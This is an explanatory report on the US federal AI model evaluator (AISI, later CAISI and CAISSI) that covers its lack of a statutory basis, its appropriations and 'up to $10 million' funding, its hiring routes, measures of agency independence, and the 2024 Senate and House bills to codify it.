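# The US federal AI evaluator: its legal basis, budget and staff, and what they mean for its independence

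## How a US government office gets its legal authority, money and staff

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US federal office whose main job is to test advanced AI models. It opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had its present name by October 2026. In this report, "the evaluator" means the office under any of these names. Its staff sign voluntary agreements with AI companies, test American and foreign models, and write guidelines for others who test models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with AISI in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The tests concentrate on risks from cybersecurity, biosecurity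 and chemical weapons, according to the office's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST released a recent set of draft guidelines, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment on November 24.

The evaluator sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement laboratory of the Commerce Department. Its director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the President. The NIST director is also an under secretary of the department, and Locascio, then the director, used both titles when testifying to Congress in *An Overview of the Budget Proposal*. The department exists to promote growth, and the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies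 (CJS)* (2026) gives NIST's purpose as promoting "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" through measurement science and standards. The evaluator's staff therefore test AI products for danger while working for a department whose job is to help the companies that sell those products.

### Legal authority without a statute

No act of Congress establishes the evaluator, and the law doesn't require one. Congress usually gives powers to a department or its head in broad terms, and a general federal law (section 301 of title 5 of the US Code) lets the head of a department make rules for dividing up its work. A Commerce Secretary can therefore set up an office, give it part of the work that the law already assigns to the department or to NIST, and appoint someone to run it. Lawyers call this delegation, and it gives the new office no powers that its superiors lacked. According to NIST (2024),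 AISI began this way, following a 2023 executive order.

A new Secretary can take back authority that a predecessor delegated, and the executive branch can also change an office's name. After Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", agencies began to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". NASA's staff were still updating their pages in November, according to Friesen (2024) in *What is Super Intelligence?*. The evaluator's change of name needed no vote in Congress, and neither would narrowing its task or merging it with another NIST unit.

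In the working paper *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2013), the political scientist Jennifer Selin distinguishes federal bureaus that a statute requires, those that a statute merely permits, and those that exist by executive order or departmental action. Presidents and department heads can reorganize or end the last kind more easily. Earlier research that Selin cites found that agencies with a basis in statute last longer, and that presidents design the agencies they create themselves to keep more influence over them. Politicians who want a policy to outlast them therefore have a reason to legislate. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), Gilardi offers this motive as one explanation for independent regulators in Western Europe, arguing that governments fear a coalition with other preferences will replace them and undo their work.

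Congress limits reorganizations through its spending bills. For fiscal 2026, it barred the agencies in the Commerce bill from reorganizing except under set procedures and required 45 days' notice of layoffs, according to *FY26 Appropriations* (2026), Federal Budget IQ's guide to the deal. NIST accordingly notified the appropriations committees of a reorganization on April 8, 2026, according to the organization chart in its fiscal 2027 budget request (NIST, 2026). Such limits slow a Secretary down but do not give the office a permanent right to exist.

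### Authorization and appropriation

A statutory authorization is an act of Congress that establishes an office or gives it duties. Passing such an act for an office that already exists is called "codifying" it. An authorization of appropriations is a provision in a law that sets how much money Congress may later provide, but it provides no money itself. An appropriation is the law that lets an agency spend money, normally for one fiscal year, which runs from October through September.

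An office can have any of these without the others. If Congress codified the evaluator and authorized $50 million a year for it, the evaluator would still have nothing to spend until Congress appropriated the money. The evaluator has in fact had money without a statute, because Congress appropriates funds for NIST's general expenses and NIST can spend some of them on an office it created.

When Congress fails to agree on new appropriations, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies funded near the previous year's level. One covered all of fiscal 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025), NIST's main research account fell by $223 million, or 20.6%, but only because the resolution left out earmarks, the sums that members of Congress direct to named outside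 projects. Funding for NIST's own laboratories did not change.

### Following $10 million

NIST's budget request goes through the Secretary's office and then the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it reaches Congress, and the evaluator does not submit its own. Gates and Szakal (2026), two NIST officials, say in their March briefing, *NIST Budget Update*, that the first stage is meant to align the request with "Administration and DOC priorities" (DOC is the Department of Commerce) and the second with the administration's. An office therefore has no official way to ask Congress for more than its superiors support.

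Congress finished the fiscal 2026 appropriations act late, and President Trump signed it on January 23, 2026. NIST's laboratories and the evaluator draw on the Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) account. The bill's text, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives that account a lump sum of $1,249,239,000 for NIST's "necessary expenses", with no deadline for spending it. Of this, $405,331,366 must go to earmarked projects, which leaves about $843.9 million for the laboratories. The bill's paragraph on the account does not mention AI or the evaluator.

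The evaluator's figure appears in the explanatory statement, which accompanies an appropriations act and sets out how Congress expects agencies to divide a lump sum. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress used the statement to call for "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI. The CAISI amount is at most 1.2% of the laboratory money.

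"No less than" sets a minimum and "up to" sets a maximum, so NIST could satisfy both instructions by spending $2 million on the evaluator and $53 million on other AI research. Headlines about "$10 million for CAISI" present the maximum Congress suggested as a guaranteed amount.

Where the words stand matters as much, because text in the act is law and text in the statement mostly is not:

| Wording in fiscal 2026 | Where it stands | Effect |
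|---|---|---|
| "not to exceed $5,000" for NIST's official receptions | The act | Legal ceiling |
| "not less than $16,400,000" for enforcing trade duties against China | The act | Legal floor |
| "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI work | Explanatory statement | Floor that the committees expect NIST to respect |
| "up to $10,000,000" for the evaluator | Explanatory statement | Ceiling of the same kind; any smaller sum complies |

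Congress can turn part of a statement into law by referring to it in the act. It did this for NIST's earmarks and for $4.86 billion that goes to the federal weather and oceans agency, but not for the evaluator. The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that committee reports and similar papers create no legal duty to spend a lump sum in a particular way. The case concerned a health program that federal officials had funded from a lump sum and then ended.

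Agencies still have strong reasons to comply, since the committees that write the statement also write next year's bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026*, which covers other agencies, says the appropriators' statement "indicates Congressional intent". The Commerce bill's appropriators also demanded a say over reprogramming (moving money from one purpose to another within an account). Federal Budget IQ reports that agencies need the committees' approval before they cut any program listed in the statement. It is unclear how much that helps an item whose wording already allows less than the full sum.

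The last step is the spending plan, in which NIST divides the lump sum among its programs. Agencies had to send Congress their plans within 45 days of the act, by March 9. The budget office's timeline includes a stage in which NIST's plan is "under Executive Branch review", so the evaluator's superiors can review its funding again after Congress has voted. In 2026 they had to decide how to absorb a $13.25 million reduction in the laboratories' share of the account. Gates and Szakal wrote that NIST would protect a list of priorities, including emerging technologies, and spread the loss across everything else.

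In the June edition of the briefing, Gates and Szakal put CAISI's existing budget at $11.0 million, slightly above the statement's ceiling, but don't explain the difference. The $10 million may have been for expansion, on top of a little money that NIST was already spending. Either way, NIST, the department and the White House budget office decide among themselves how much the evaluator gets, within limits that Congress has mostly left flexible.

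### Three ways to hire

Most federal employees hold ordinary civil service posts. The law protects them from dismissal without cause, but full protection begins only after probation, which lasts for the first year or two in a post. Until then, managers can dismiss them with few procedural steps. A new office is vulnerable to such dismissals because most of its staff are recent hires, however senior they are in their field. The evaluator was little more than a year old when the government carried out mass dismissals of probationary staff in early 2025.

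NIST may also appoint "critical technical experts" outside the normal federal appointment and pay rules. This could help it compete with AI companies, which pay far more than the federal salary scale and hire much faster. The effect of such exemptions on independence is less clear. Selin notes that looser personnel rules can allow political favoritism, but finds that agencies with exempt employees tend to have more independent leadership. Selin suggests this is because exemptions let an agency recruit specialists who are harder to overrule because they know more than the politicians above them.

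Fellows come for a limited term, often from a university or a nonprofit organization. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, for instance, these institutions can lend people to an agency for up to two years, renewable for two more. Fellows bring skills quickly and cheaply, but a superior can reduce their number without dismissing anyone by letting their terms run out.

### Five means of control

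An official above an office can shape its work by controlling its mandate, money, staff, director and publications. The mandate covers what the office may examine and on what terms. In 2026, for example, CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Money and staff determine how much the office can do. No statute sets a term or qualifications for CAISI's director or requires CAISI to publish its test results. For each of these five controls, it matters who holds it, whether any law limits its use, and whether anyone has used it to change or suppress a technical judgment.

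Political control of an agency is acceptable in itself. Lewis and Selin, in *Political Control and the Forms of Agency Independence*, start from the view that an agency's policies are legitimate only if elected officials can hold the agency to account. An evaluator that nobody could direct would have its own problems. But control becomes a problem when it extends to the evaluator's findings, because an election cannot settle whether a model is dangerous.

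Political scientists have tried to measure how far the law shields agencies from such control. The best-known US attempt is Selin (2015), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, which replaced the usual division between "independent commissions" and everything else with data on 50 structural features of 321 agencies and bureaus. The 2013 working paper gives the details. Of those features, 27 went into the model, in two groups:

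- Independence of decision makers (17 features): whether the body is a bureau, sits in a cabinet department or belongs to the President's own executive office; whether a statute requires or merely permits it; the number of its leaders, the length and staggering of their terms, and the rules on quorum and removal; who selects the head; requirements of expertise, party balance and freedom from conflicts of interest; and exemption of employees from civil service law.
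- Independence of policy decisions (10 features): freedom from OMB review of budgets, rules and communications with Congress; power to go to court without the Justice Department; funding outside appropriations; requirements for outside approval; advisory committees; an inspector general; power to decide individual cases; and administrative law judges.

Nobody can observe independence directly, so Selin treats it as a hidden quantity that the features measure imperfectly. The model assumes that feature *j* of agency *i* follows a normal distribution with mean β<sub>j0</sub> + β<sub>j1</sub>x*<sub>i</sub>, where x*<sub>i</sub> is the agency's hidden independence and β<sub>j1</sub>, the loading, is how closely the feature tracks it. Each feature counts toward only one of the two dimensions. A Bayesian simulation estimates the loadings and the agencies' scores together, with a margin of uncertainty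 for each. Both scales have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The Federal Reserve Board scores 1.866 on decision makers and 3.819 on policy decisions. NIST scores 0.191 and −0.145, about average on the first scale and slightly below average on the second. The evaluator did not exist in 2013, so it has no score, but it resembles the many bureaus at the bottom of the scales, which sit inside larger agencies and have no statute. One of these, a procurement bureau called the Office of Acquisition Policy, scores −0.792 and −0.556.

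Selin also compared the scores with officials' perceptions. In a 2007–2008 survey, nearly 2,400 federal executives had rated the White House's influence over policy in their agencies from 0 to 4. Across the 86 agencies with usable data, executives reported less influence at agencies whose policy decisions were scored as more independent. The predicted rating was 3.7 for an agency structured like the White House drug policy office and 2.5 for one structured like the Federal Reserve. Limits on who may lead the agency made no detectable difference to the ratings. Hanretty, in *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence*, similarly found that the method of appointing executives was unrelated to formal independence among 175 regulators worldwide.

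The choice of director can do harm even when staff report little interference because, as Selin notes, a president who has put a loyal person in charge may never need to intervene. The scores also measure only an agency's legal independence, which may differ from how it behaves. Selin's example is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which scores high on both scales but still followed presidential preferences after the 2008 financial crisis. The measure is also less useful for judging an office that produces test reports, because none of its 27 features is a right to publish findings. The closest is freedom from OMB review of what an agency sends to Congress.

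## Creation by executive action and the first $10 million, 2023 to 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on October 30, 2023. Two days later, during the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would have an AI safety institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) said it would establish AISI through NIST to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models".

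Accounts differ on who created the office. Fortune (2025) credited Biden, while Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* credited the Commerce Department. The department's headline is consistent with both, since it describes Commerce as acting "at the direction of President Biden".

The founding date is also unclear. NIST's February 2024 bulletin *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* says that AISI "will be established" and, two sentences later, that it "was established". A year after the order, the Department of Commerce listed AISI among the things it had "established, staffed and stood up". The office was announced on November 1, 2023, and took shape over the following months.

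Who created AISI affects how easily a later administration could close it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025. If Biden had created AISI in that order, the revocation would have removed its basis. If the Commerce Secretary created it, the revocation did not close the office, and the next Secretary could decide what to do with it.

### Tasks without an office

The order's full text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains no mention of an AI safety institute. NIST's main assignment is in section 4.1(a), where Biden gave the Commerce Secretary, "acting through" the NIST director, 270 days (until July 26, 2024) to produce:

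- companions to two existing NIST guides, the AI Risk Management Framework and the Secure Software Development Framework, to cover generative AI;
- an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- guidelines to help developers with red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find flaws and dangerous behavior in a system;
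- testing environments, in coordination with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

Where Biden wanted a new body, the order explicitly provides for one. Section 12 begins "There is established" and sets up a White House AI Council, with a chair and 28 other members listed by title. Elsewhere, Biden told the Homeland Security Secretary to establish an AI Safety and Security Board, and the Energy Secretary to establish an office to coordinate AI work across the 17 national laboratories. The order has no similar line for AISI, though one would have been easy to add.

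The order gave the Commerce Secretary tasks, which the department assigned to a new office, AISI. Biden may well have separately told Commerce to set up AISI, as the press release's headline suggests, but the order doesn't contain that instruction.

The department also gave AISI a larger role than the order required. The three specific jobs listed in the press release (standards for testing models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and testing environments for researchers) follow the order closely. But for the evaluation of models, the order required NIST only to produce guidance and benchmarks. Biden assigned the Department of Energy to build the government's own tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. AISI's leading role in evaluating advanced models, which became the evaluator's main work, comes from the press release. A later Commerce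 Secretary could therefore have narrowed that role even if the order had stayed in force.

The order used one compulsory power over AI developers, but gave it to the Commerce Secretary rather than NIST. Under section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act, the Secretary was to require companies to report on their most powerful models. At first this meant models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their own red-team tests. NIST was to write the guidance for those tests. The section did not require companies to give the government a model to test.

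Nor did the order provide money. Section 13(b) makes everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations".

### What existing law allowed

An executive order directs officials to use powers they already have, so AISI's work had to rest on laws that Congress had passed earlier. The most specific of these is section 22A of the NIST Act (15 U.S.C. 278h-1), "Standards for artificial intelligence". Congress added this section through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. In 2022, Congress amended the section to cover testing environments.

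Part of the section sets duties for NIST, which "shall" advance standards and guidelines for AI, support standards for trustworthy systems and for detecting bias, and take part in the organizations that set standards. NIST also had to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which became the AI Risk Management Framework.

Other parts allow, but do not require, the NIST director to support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including their resistance to deliberate attacks, and on benchmarks and auditing methods. The director may also establish testbeds to examine the vulnerabilities that cause AI systems to fail, and may sign contracts and cooperative research agreements on whatever terms the director considers appropriate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists a separate law on cooperative research agreements,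 15 U.S.C. 3710a, among NIST's authorities.

Together these provisions cover most of what Commerce wanted from AISI, including writing guidelines and developing benchmarks. They less clearly cover testing how useful a particular company's unreleased model would be to a weapons maker, because Congress was writing about research and standards. But the testbed provision comes close to covering such tests, and NIST can lawfully obtain the model through a cooperative agreement.

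The law leaves out almost everything that would make an evaluator secure or independent. Section 22A does not establish an office for testing AI, give such an office a director, or require NIST to test any model. It gives NIST no right of access to a company's systems and no duty to publish what it finds. "Institute" in the section means NIST itself, except in a clause that lets NIST's director support "one or more institutes". Those are the national AI research institutes, which universities and other outside organizations run with federal grants.

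The neighboring section of the code does require the NIST director to keep the House and Senate science committees "fully and currently informed" of all NIST's activities. Congress is therefore legally entitled to know what the evaluator is doing, but the information comes from the evaluator's superior, and the section doesn't require the director to inform the public.

Section 22A also authorized appropriations for NIST's AI work, rising from $64 million in fiscal 2021 to $85.18 million in 2024 and $93.7 million in 2025, the last year listed. But Congress had not yet appropriated anything for AISI when Commerce announced it.

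### The first $10 million

On January 5, 2024, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell sent a letter asking the Senate's Commerce appropriators for $10 million to establish AISI (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). They understood that NIST would use the money to hire specialists in red-teaming and capability evaluation, speed up its work on testing environments, form a joint research center, and support a consortium of companies and other outside groups.

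Congress finished the fiscal 2024 appropriations act in March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year. The accompanying explanatory statement provided "up to $10 million" for AISI. The act gave that statement the same standing as one from a House–Senate conference committee, according to the Congressional Record (2024), but the sum was still not legally binding.

The sponsors presented the funding as new support. In a press release from the Senate Democrats, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called it "a strong down payment" on Biden's order. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the four letter-writers praised "$10 million in initial funding", without the words "up to".

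NIST's own account was less cheerful. In a budget briefing from June 2024, Szakal, then acting director of NIST's Program Coordination Office, described the money as a "reprogramming of NIST base STRS funding". Congress had cut the total for NIST's laboratories from $890 million to $857 million, and NIST was to take up to $10 million for AISI out of the lower sum. The briefing's figures, in millions of dollars, show where the rest of NIST's money went:

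| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories (including AISI from 2024) | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 62.5 | 222.8 | 0 |
| NIST's buildings | 130.0 | 87.8 | 311.5 |
| Earmarks for outside construction | 332.3 | 80.2 | 0 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 |

Excluding earmarks, NIST's budget fell by $75.5 million, or about 6%. Its total budget fell by more, but much of that fall came from a reduction in construction earmarks. All of the STRS account's $127 million growth, to $1,080 million, was in earmarks.

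Congress gave AISI no new money, so its $10 million had to come out of the NIST laboratories' budget. If NIST spent the full $10 million on AISI, the laboratories had $847.2 million for everything else, down from $890.5 million the year before. That is a cut of $43.3 million, or almost 5% before inflation. AISI accounted for less than a quarter of the cut, so the laboratories' other work would have lost funding even without it.

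NIST could not spread the loss evenly. Following the act and its explanatory statement, it planned to hold 16 areas at their 2023 funding levels, including quantum science, cybersecurity, forensic science and graphene research. The cuts, and any money AISI received, had to come from the remaining programs.

Locascio, then NIST's director, described the results at a House hearing in May. Axios (2024) reported that NIST had frozen hiring and let go of students and postdoctoral researchers working on standards for electric vehicles, clinical medicine and biology. NIST had also cut back some programs, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service, AIP.

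Starting the office this way affected its independence. AISI had no protected budget, so its funding depended on how much the NIST director was willing to take from other laboratories. Those laboratories had a reason to want the money back, and the words "up to" allowed a later director to return it.

### A second $10 million from another fund

AISI soon received money from outside NIST's appropriation as well. In July 2024 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal property and purchasing, announced that the Technology Modernization Fund had awarded Commerce $10 million for AISI (GSA, *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, 2024). The fund pays for improvements to agencies' computer systems, and a board of government technology officials chooses the projects. In his AI order, Biden had told this board to consider giving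 priority to AI projects for at least a year.

The award matched the most that AISI could receive from NIST's budget that year, so it could double the office's resources. But it funded a project and gave AISI no claim to the same sum the next year. Its stated purpose was also narrower than AISI's mission. AISI was to give federal agencies a standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, which they lacked. As with the reprogrammed money, executive branch officials had decided to give AISI the award.

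### The request for fiscal 2025

The Biden administration asked for much more in its next budget. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024), published in March, requests an increase of $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI research, testing and standards. Locascio (2024), in *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, put the total at $50.0 million, which presumably includes money NIST was already spending. The total covered both AISI and NIST's other work under Biden's order.

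The request comes to about $1.1 million for each new AI position. In the same document, NIST asked for $13.9 million and 41 positions for quantum science, or about $340,000 per position. NIST evidently meant to spend most of the AI money on things other than salaries. Locascio's testimony mentions testing infrastructure, and the computing power needed to test large models is expensive.

NIST's budget submission planned to pay for this by dropping all the earmarks in the agency's 2023 budget, which would save $394.8 million. But Congress had just put $303 million of earmarks into the 2024 budget, and its members were unlikely to give up projects in their own states and districts to fund an AI testing office.

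On April 23, 2024, more than 80 companies, universities and advocacy groups urged appropriators in both chambers to give AISI the full $47.7 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which published their letter. The signers ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere also signed, although they develop the kind of AI models AISI was meant to evaluate. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not sign.

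Companies had reasons to lobby for the budget of an office that tests their products. AISI could not fine them or block a release, and a federal testing standard could spare them a variety of others. The letter praised NIST as "trusted and impartial" and did not mention new powers for it. Such support helped AISI's case for funding, but it does not show that the companies would have backed an evaluator with authority over them.

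The letter also warned that cuts to the rest of NIST would hurt its AI work. At the hearing in May, Locascio said NIST was on track to meet all its deadlines under the order but that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for AISI. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that Congress had cut NIST's budget and seemed ready to do so again, Axios reported. The increase never came, because a stopgap law extended the 2024 arrangement through September 2025, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2026).

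### Competing with leaking roofs

AISI competed for money with NIST's other needs, including the upkeep of its buildings. In March 2024 the Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees, officials and others, who described black mold, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet connections, leaks and floods at NIST's campuses in Maryland and Colorado, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

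Locascio testified that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars and that power failures and surges were damaging equipment at a laboratory in Boulder. She cited an estimate by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, that about 63% of NIST's research facilities fell short of federal standards for building conditions.

According to the June 2024 briefing, NIST had put off more than $1 billion of maintenance. Congress nonetheless cut funding for NIST's buildings by about a third, to $87.8 million. Recurring annual costs took $54.6 million of that, leaving $33.2 million for repairs and safety projects.

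A leaking roof would disrupt AISI's software testing less than a microscope laboratory's work, though AISI did need reliable power and internet. Its greater difficulty was that its parent agency had other urgent needs for any spare money, many of them in laboratories with far longer records than AISI, which was only a few months old.

### First staff and company agreements

In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as AISI's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. Kelly had been an economic policy adviser in the Biden White House, and Tabassi had led NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework. Because no statute created the posts, Raimondo could fill them without Senate confirmation. Neither appointee had a fixed term that would outlast a change of government.

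The first year's money could pay for only a small staff. NIST's budget submission implies an average cost of about $316,000 per full-time employee in its laboratory programs, including equipment and other expenses. At that rate, $10 million would support about 30 people, and fewer if AISI bought much computing power. Fortune reported that NIST as a whole had roughly 3,400 employees.

Another weakness was that most people who joined AISI after its director arrived would still have been on probation in early 2025.

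AISI supplemented its staff with a consortium of outside organizations. NIST invited organizations to join on November 2, 2023, the day after the announcement, and its call for members described the consortium as a "core element" of the new institute. A year later it had about 280 members. They included universities such as Stanford and companies such as Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). The consortium gave a small office access to expertise it could not afford to hire, but it also gave AI companies a part in developing the methods for testing their own products. By May 2024 AISI also had a presence in the San Francisco area, close to many of those companies, according to the Department of Commerce.

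On August 29, 2024, AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety research, testing and evaluation, the first of their kind, according to NIST. The agreements provided for access to the companies' major new models before and after release. Neither Biden's order nor section 22A had given NIST a right to examine a private company's model.

AISI now had models to test, but only with the companies' consent. A voluntary agreement is hard to enforce if a company no longer wants to cooperate, and an evaluator that expects to need a company's next model has a reason to avoid offending that company. This dependence differed from AISI's dependence on NIST and the Commerce Secretary, and more money would not have removed it.

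At the end of 2024, AISI had a director, a small staff and agreements with two leading AI companies. That December, Bloomberg Government reported that the office also had supporters in both parties. Some of them had spent the year trying to establish it in law.

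## The 2024 bills to write the institute into law

Senators Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) on April 18, 2024, to write the institute into law. Seven senators from both parties joined them, including Majority Leader Schumer. In September, leaders of the House science committee introduced a shorter bill with the same purpose. Both bills passed in committee by voice vote, but neither got any further before that Congress ended in January 2025.

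### The Senate bill

S. 4178 exists in two versions, and the first, from April, would have given AISI more powers and duties. Under that version, NIST's under secretary would appoint a director, who would report directly to the under secretary. The director could hire full-time staff, sign contracts and accept gifts. The institute would carry out "regular benchmarking and capability evaluations" and help run a voluntary testing program for AI developers, with public reports if the officials in charge thought them appropriate.

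The committee pulled the bill from a meeting in May, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). When it took the bill up on July 31, Cantwell and Young offered a substitute for the whole text. The substitute would add a section 22B to the NIST Act, directly after the section on AI standards that Congress had passed in 2020. NIST's director would have 90 days to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" within NIST, with the mission of helping companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. Its functions would include:

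- assessing AI systems, using information that is public or that companies volunteer;
- supporting red-teaming, and coordinating with allied countries on test environments;
- publishing guidance to protect AI models from attacks during training, such as the planting of corrupted data;
- developing ways to detect and label AI-generated content;
- cataloging existing methods of evaluation and testing whether they work.

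Companies could ignore all of it. The technical standards would be "voluntary, consensus-based", and the bill would give NIST's director no new enforcement authority.

The substitute dropped the clauses on appointing a director and hiring staff. It still refers once to a "Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", apparently a leftover from the April version. It assigned the testing program for developers to NIST's under secretary and the Energy Secretary, with no role for the institute's director, and removed the line about public reports. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) criticized the lack of a director. It also objected to verbs such as "supporting" and "coordinating", arguing that the institute should be able to run tests itself.

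S. 4178 would have authorized no money for the institute. It would have raised the number of critical technical experts NIST could appoint from 15 to 30, and extended the power to appoint them to the end of 2035. The limit of 30 applied only to this special hiring route, and NIST could still have assigned ordinary employees to the institute. The Future of Life Institute read it as a limit on the federal institute's whole staff and called it "extremely restrictive".

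### The committee's vote and amendments

The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) approved the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. DLA Piper reported that Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had tried to strike the section establishing the institute. Another Cruz amendment would have replaced the bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar. Axios reported that no other senator supported it.

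The committee did adopt several amendments, four of which shaped the final text:

- Ted Budd, a Republican, added a bar on China's joining US-led coalitions on AI standards until it meets its World Trade Organization commitments.
- Young added a nonprofit foundation that could raise private money to support NIST. NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to it.
- Cruz added controls on "temporary fellows", defined as anyone working for an agency who is not a federal employee. Fellows would have to certify that they would not perform inherently governmental functions, and inspectors general would audit their work and who paid them each year.
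- Cruz also added an order to the President to forbid agencies from promoting any of 13 ideas. Some concern race and sex in general, such as the idea that one race is superior. Others concern AI, such as the idea that developers should check their systems for unequal effects on different groups before release.

Cruz's second amendment would have restricted what the institute could write about bias in AI, although section 22A already directed NIST to support standards for detecting such bias. Even when a statute protects an office from its department, Congress can still decide which technical advice the office may give.

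The amendment on fellows addressed a real risk that a company or donor could pay for someone who helps test AI models. But AISI was small and needed outside specialists. The Future of Life Institute warned that the restrictions might discourage qualified people from helping. It also worried that donors to Young's foundation could gain influence over AISI.

### The House bill

Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, the Republican and Democrat who led the House's AI task force, introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497) on September 9. Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the two senior members of the science committee, joined them. The committee amended the bill and approved it by voice vote two days later, according to Tech Policy Press.

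As introduced, the bill would have required NIST's under secretary to establish a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". It did not mention AISI, but the department would presumably have turned AISI into that center. The under secretary, or someone the under secretary chose, would have been the center's director. The center's activities "may include" evaluating AI capabilities, but the bill required the under secretary to assess how AI systems could create risks for the economy or national security.

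| | S. 4178, committee version | H.R. 9497, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Name of office | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline for opening | 90 days | None; depends on appropriations |
| Director | Not specified | NIST's under secretary or a designee |
| Money authorized for the office | None | $10 million, for fiscal 2025 only |
| Critical technical experts | Up to 30, until the end of 2035 | Up to 15, until 2029 |
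| Companies' information | Exempt from public-records requests if the company calls it confidential | No government agency may use it to regulate the company that supplied it |
| Regular reports to Congress | On the consortium of outside organizations | On the center's budget and goals |
| Duty to publish test results | None | None |
| End date | None for the institute | Six years after enactment |

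The House ban on regulatory use would have covered state and local agencies as well as federal ones. It would have given companies a reason to share their models, since nothing they handed over could lead to a new rule against them. The Future of Life Institute called the ban "highly risky" because it would apply even if a test revealed an urgent danger.

### The campaign for a statute

On July 29, two days before the Senate committee's vote, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and other groups sent the committee a letter with 50 signers, arguing that a statutory basis would ensure that companies of all sizes "continue to have a voice" in developing standards. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Senate bill the same week, according to Transformer. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the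 endorsers of the House bill.

The largest effort was an October 21 letter to the leaders of both chambers from more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organized it (ITI and ARI 2024). The signers included Anthropic, Google and Meta, which had not signed the April letter on AISI's budget, as well as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and several groups concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The signers asked Congress to act before the end of the year and warned that the United States might otherwise be "letting other countries write the rules". They wrote that legislation would give "much needed certainty to NIST's role in AI safety and reliability".

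In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called authorization "the single most important AI policy lawmakers can pass" that year. Jason Oxman, ITI's president, urged Congress to authorize AISI "permanently". The letter backed both bills, although the House version would have expired after six years.

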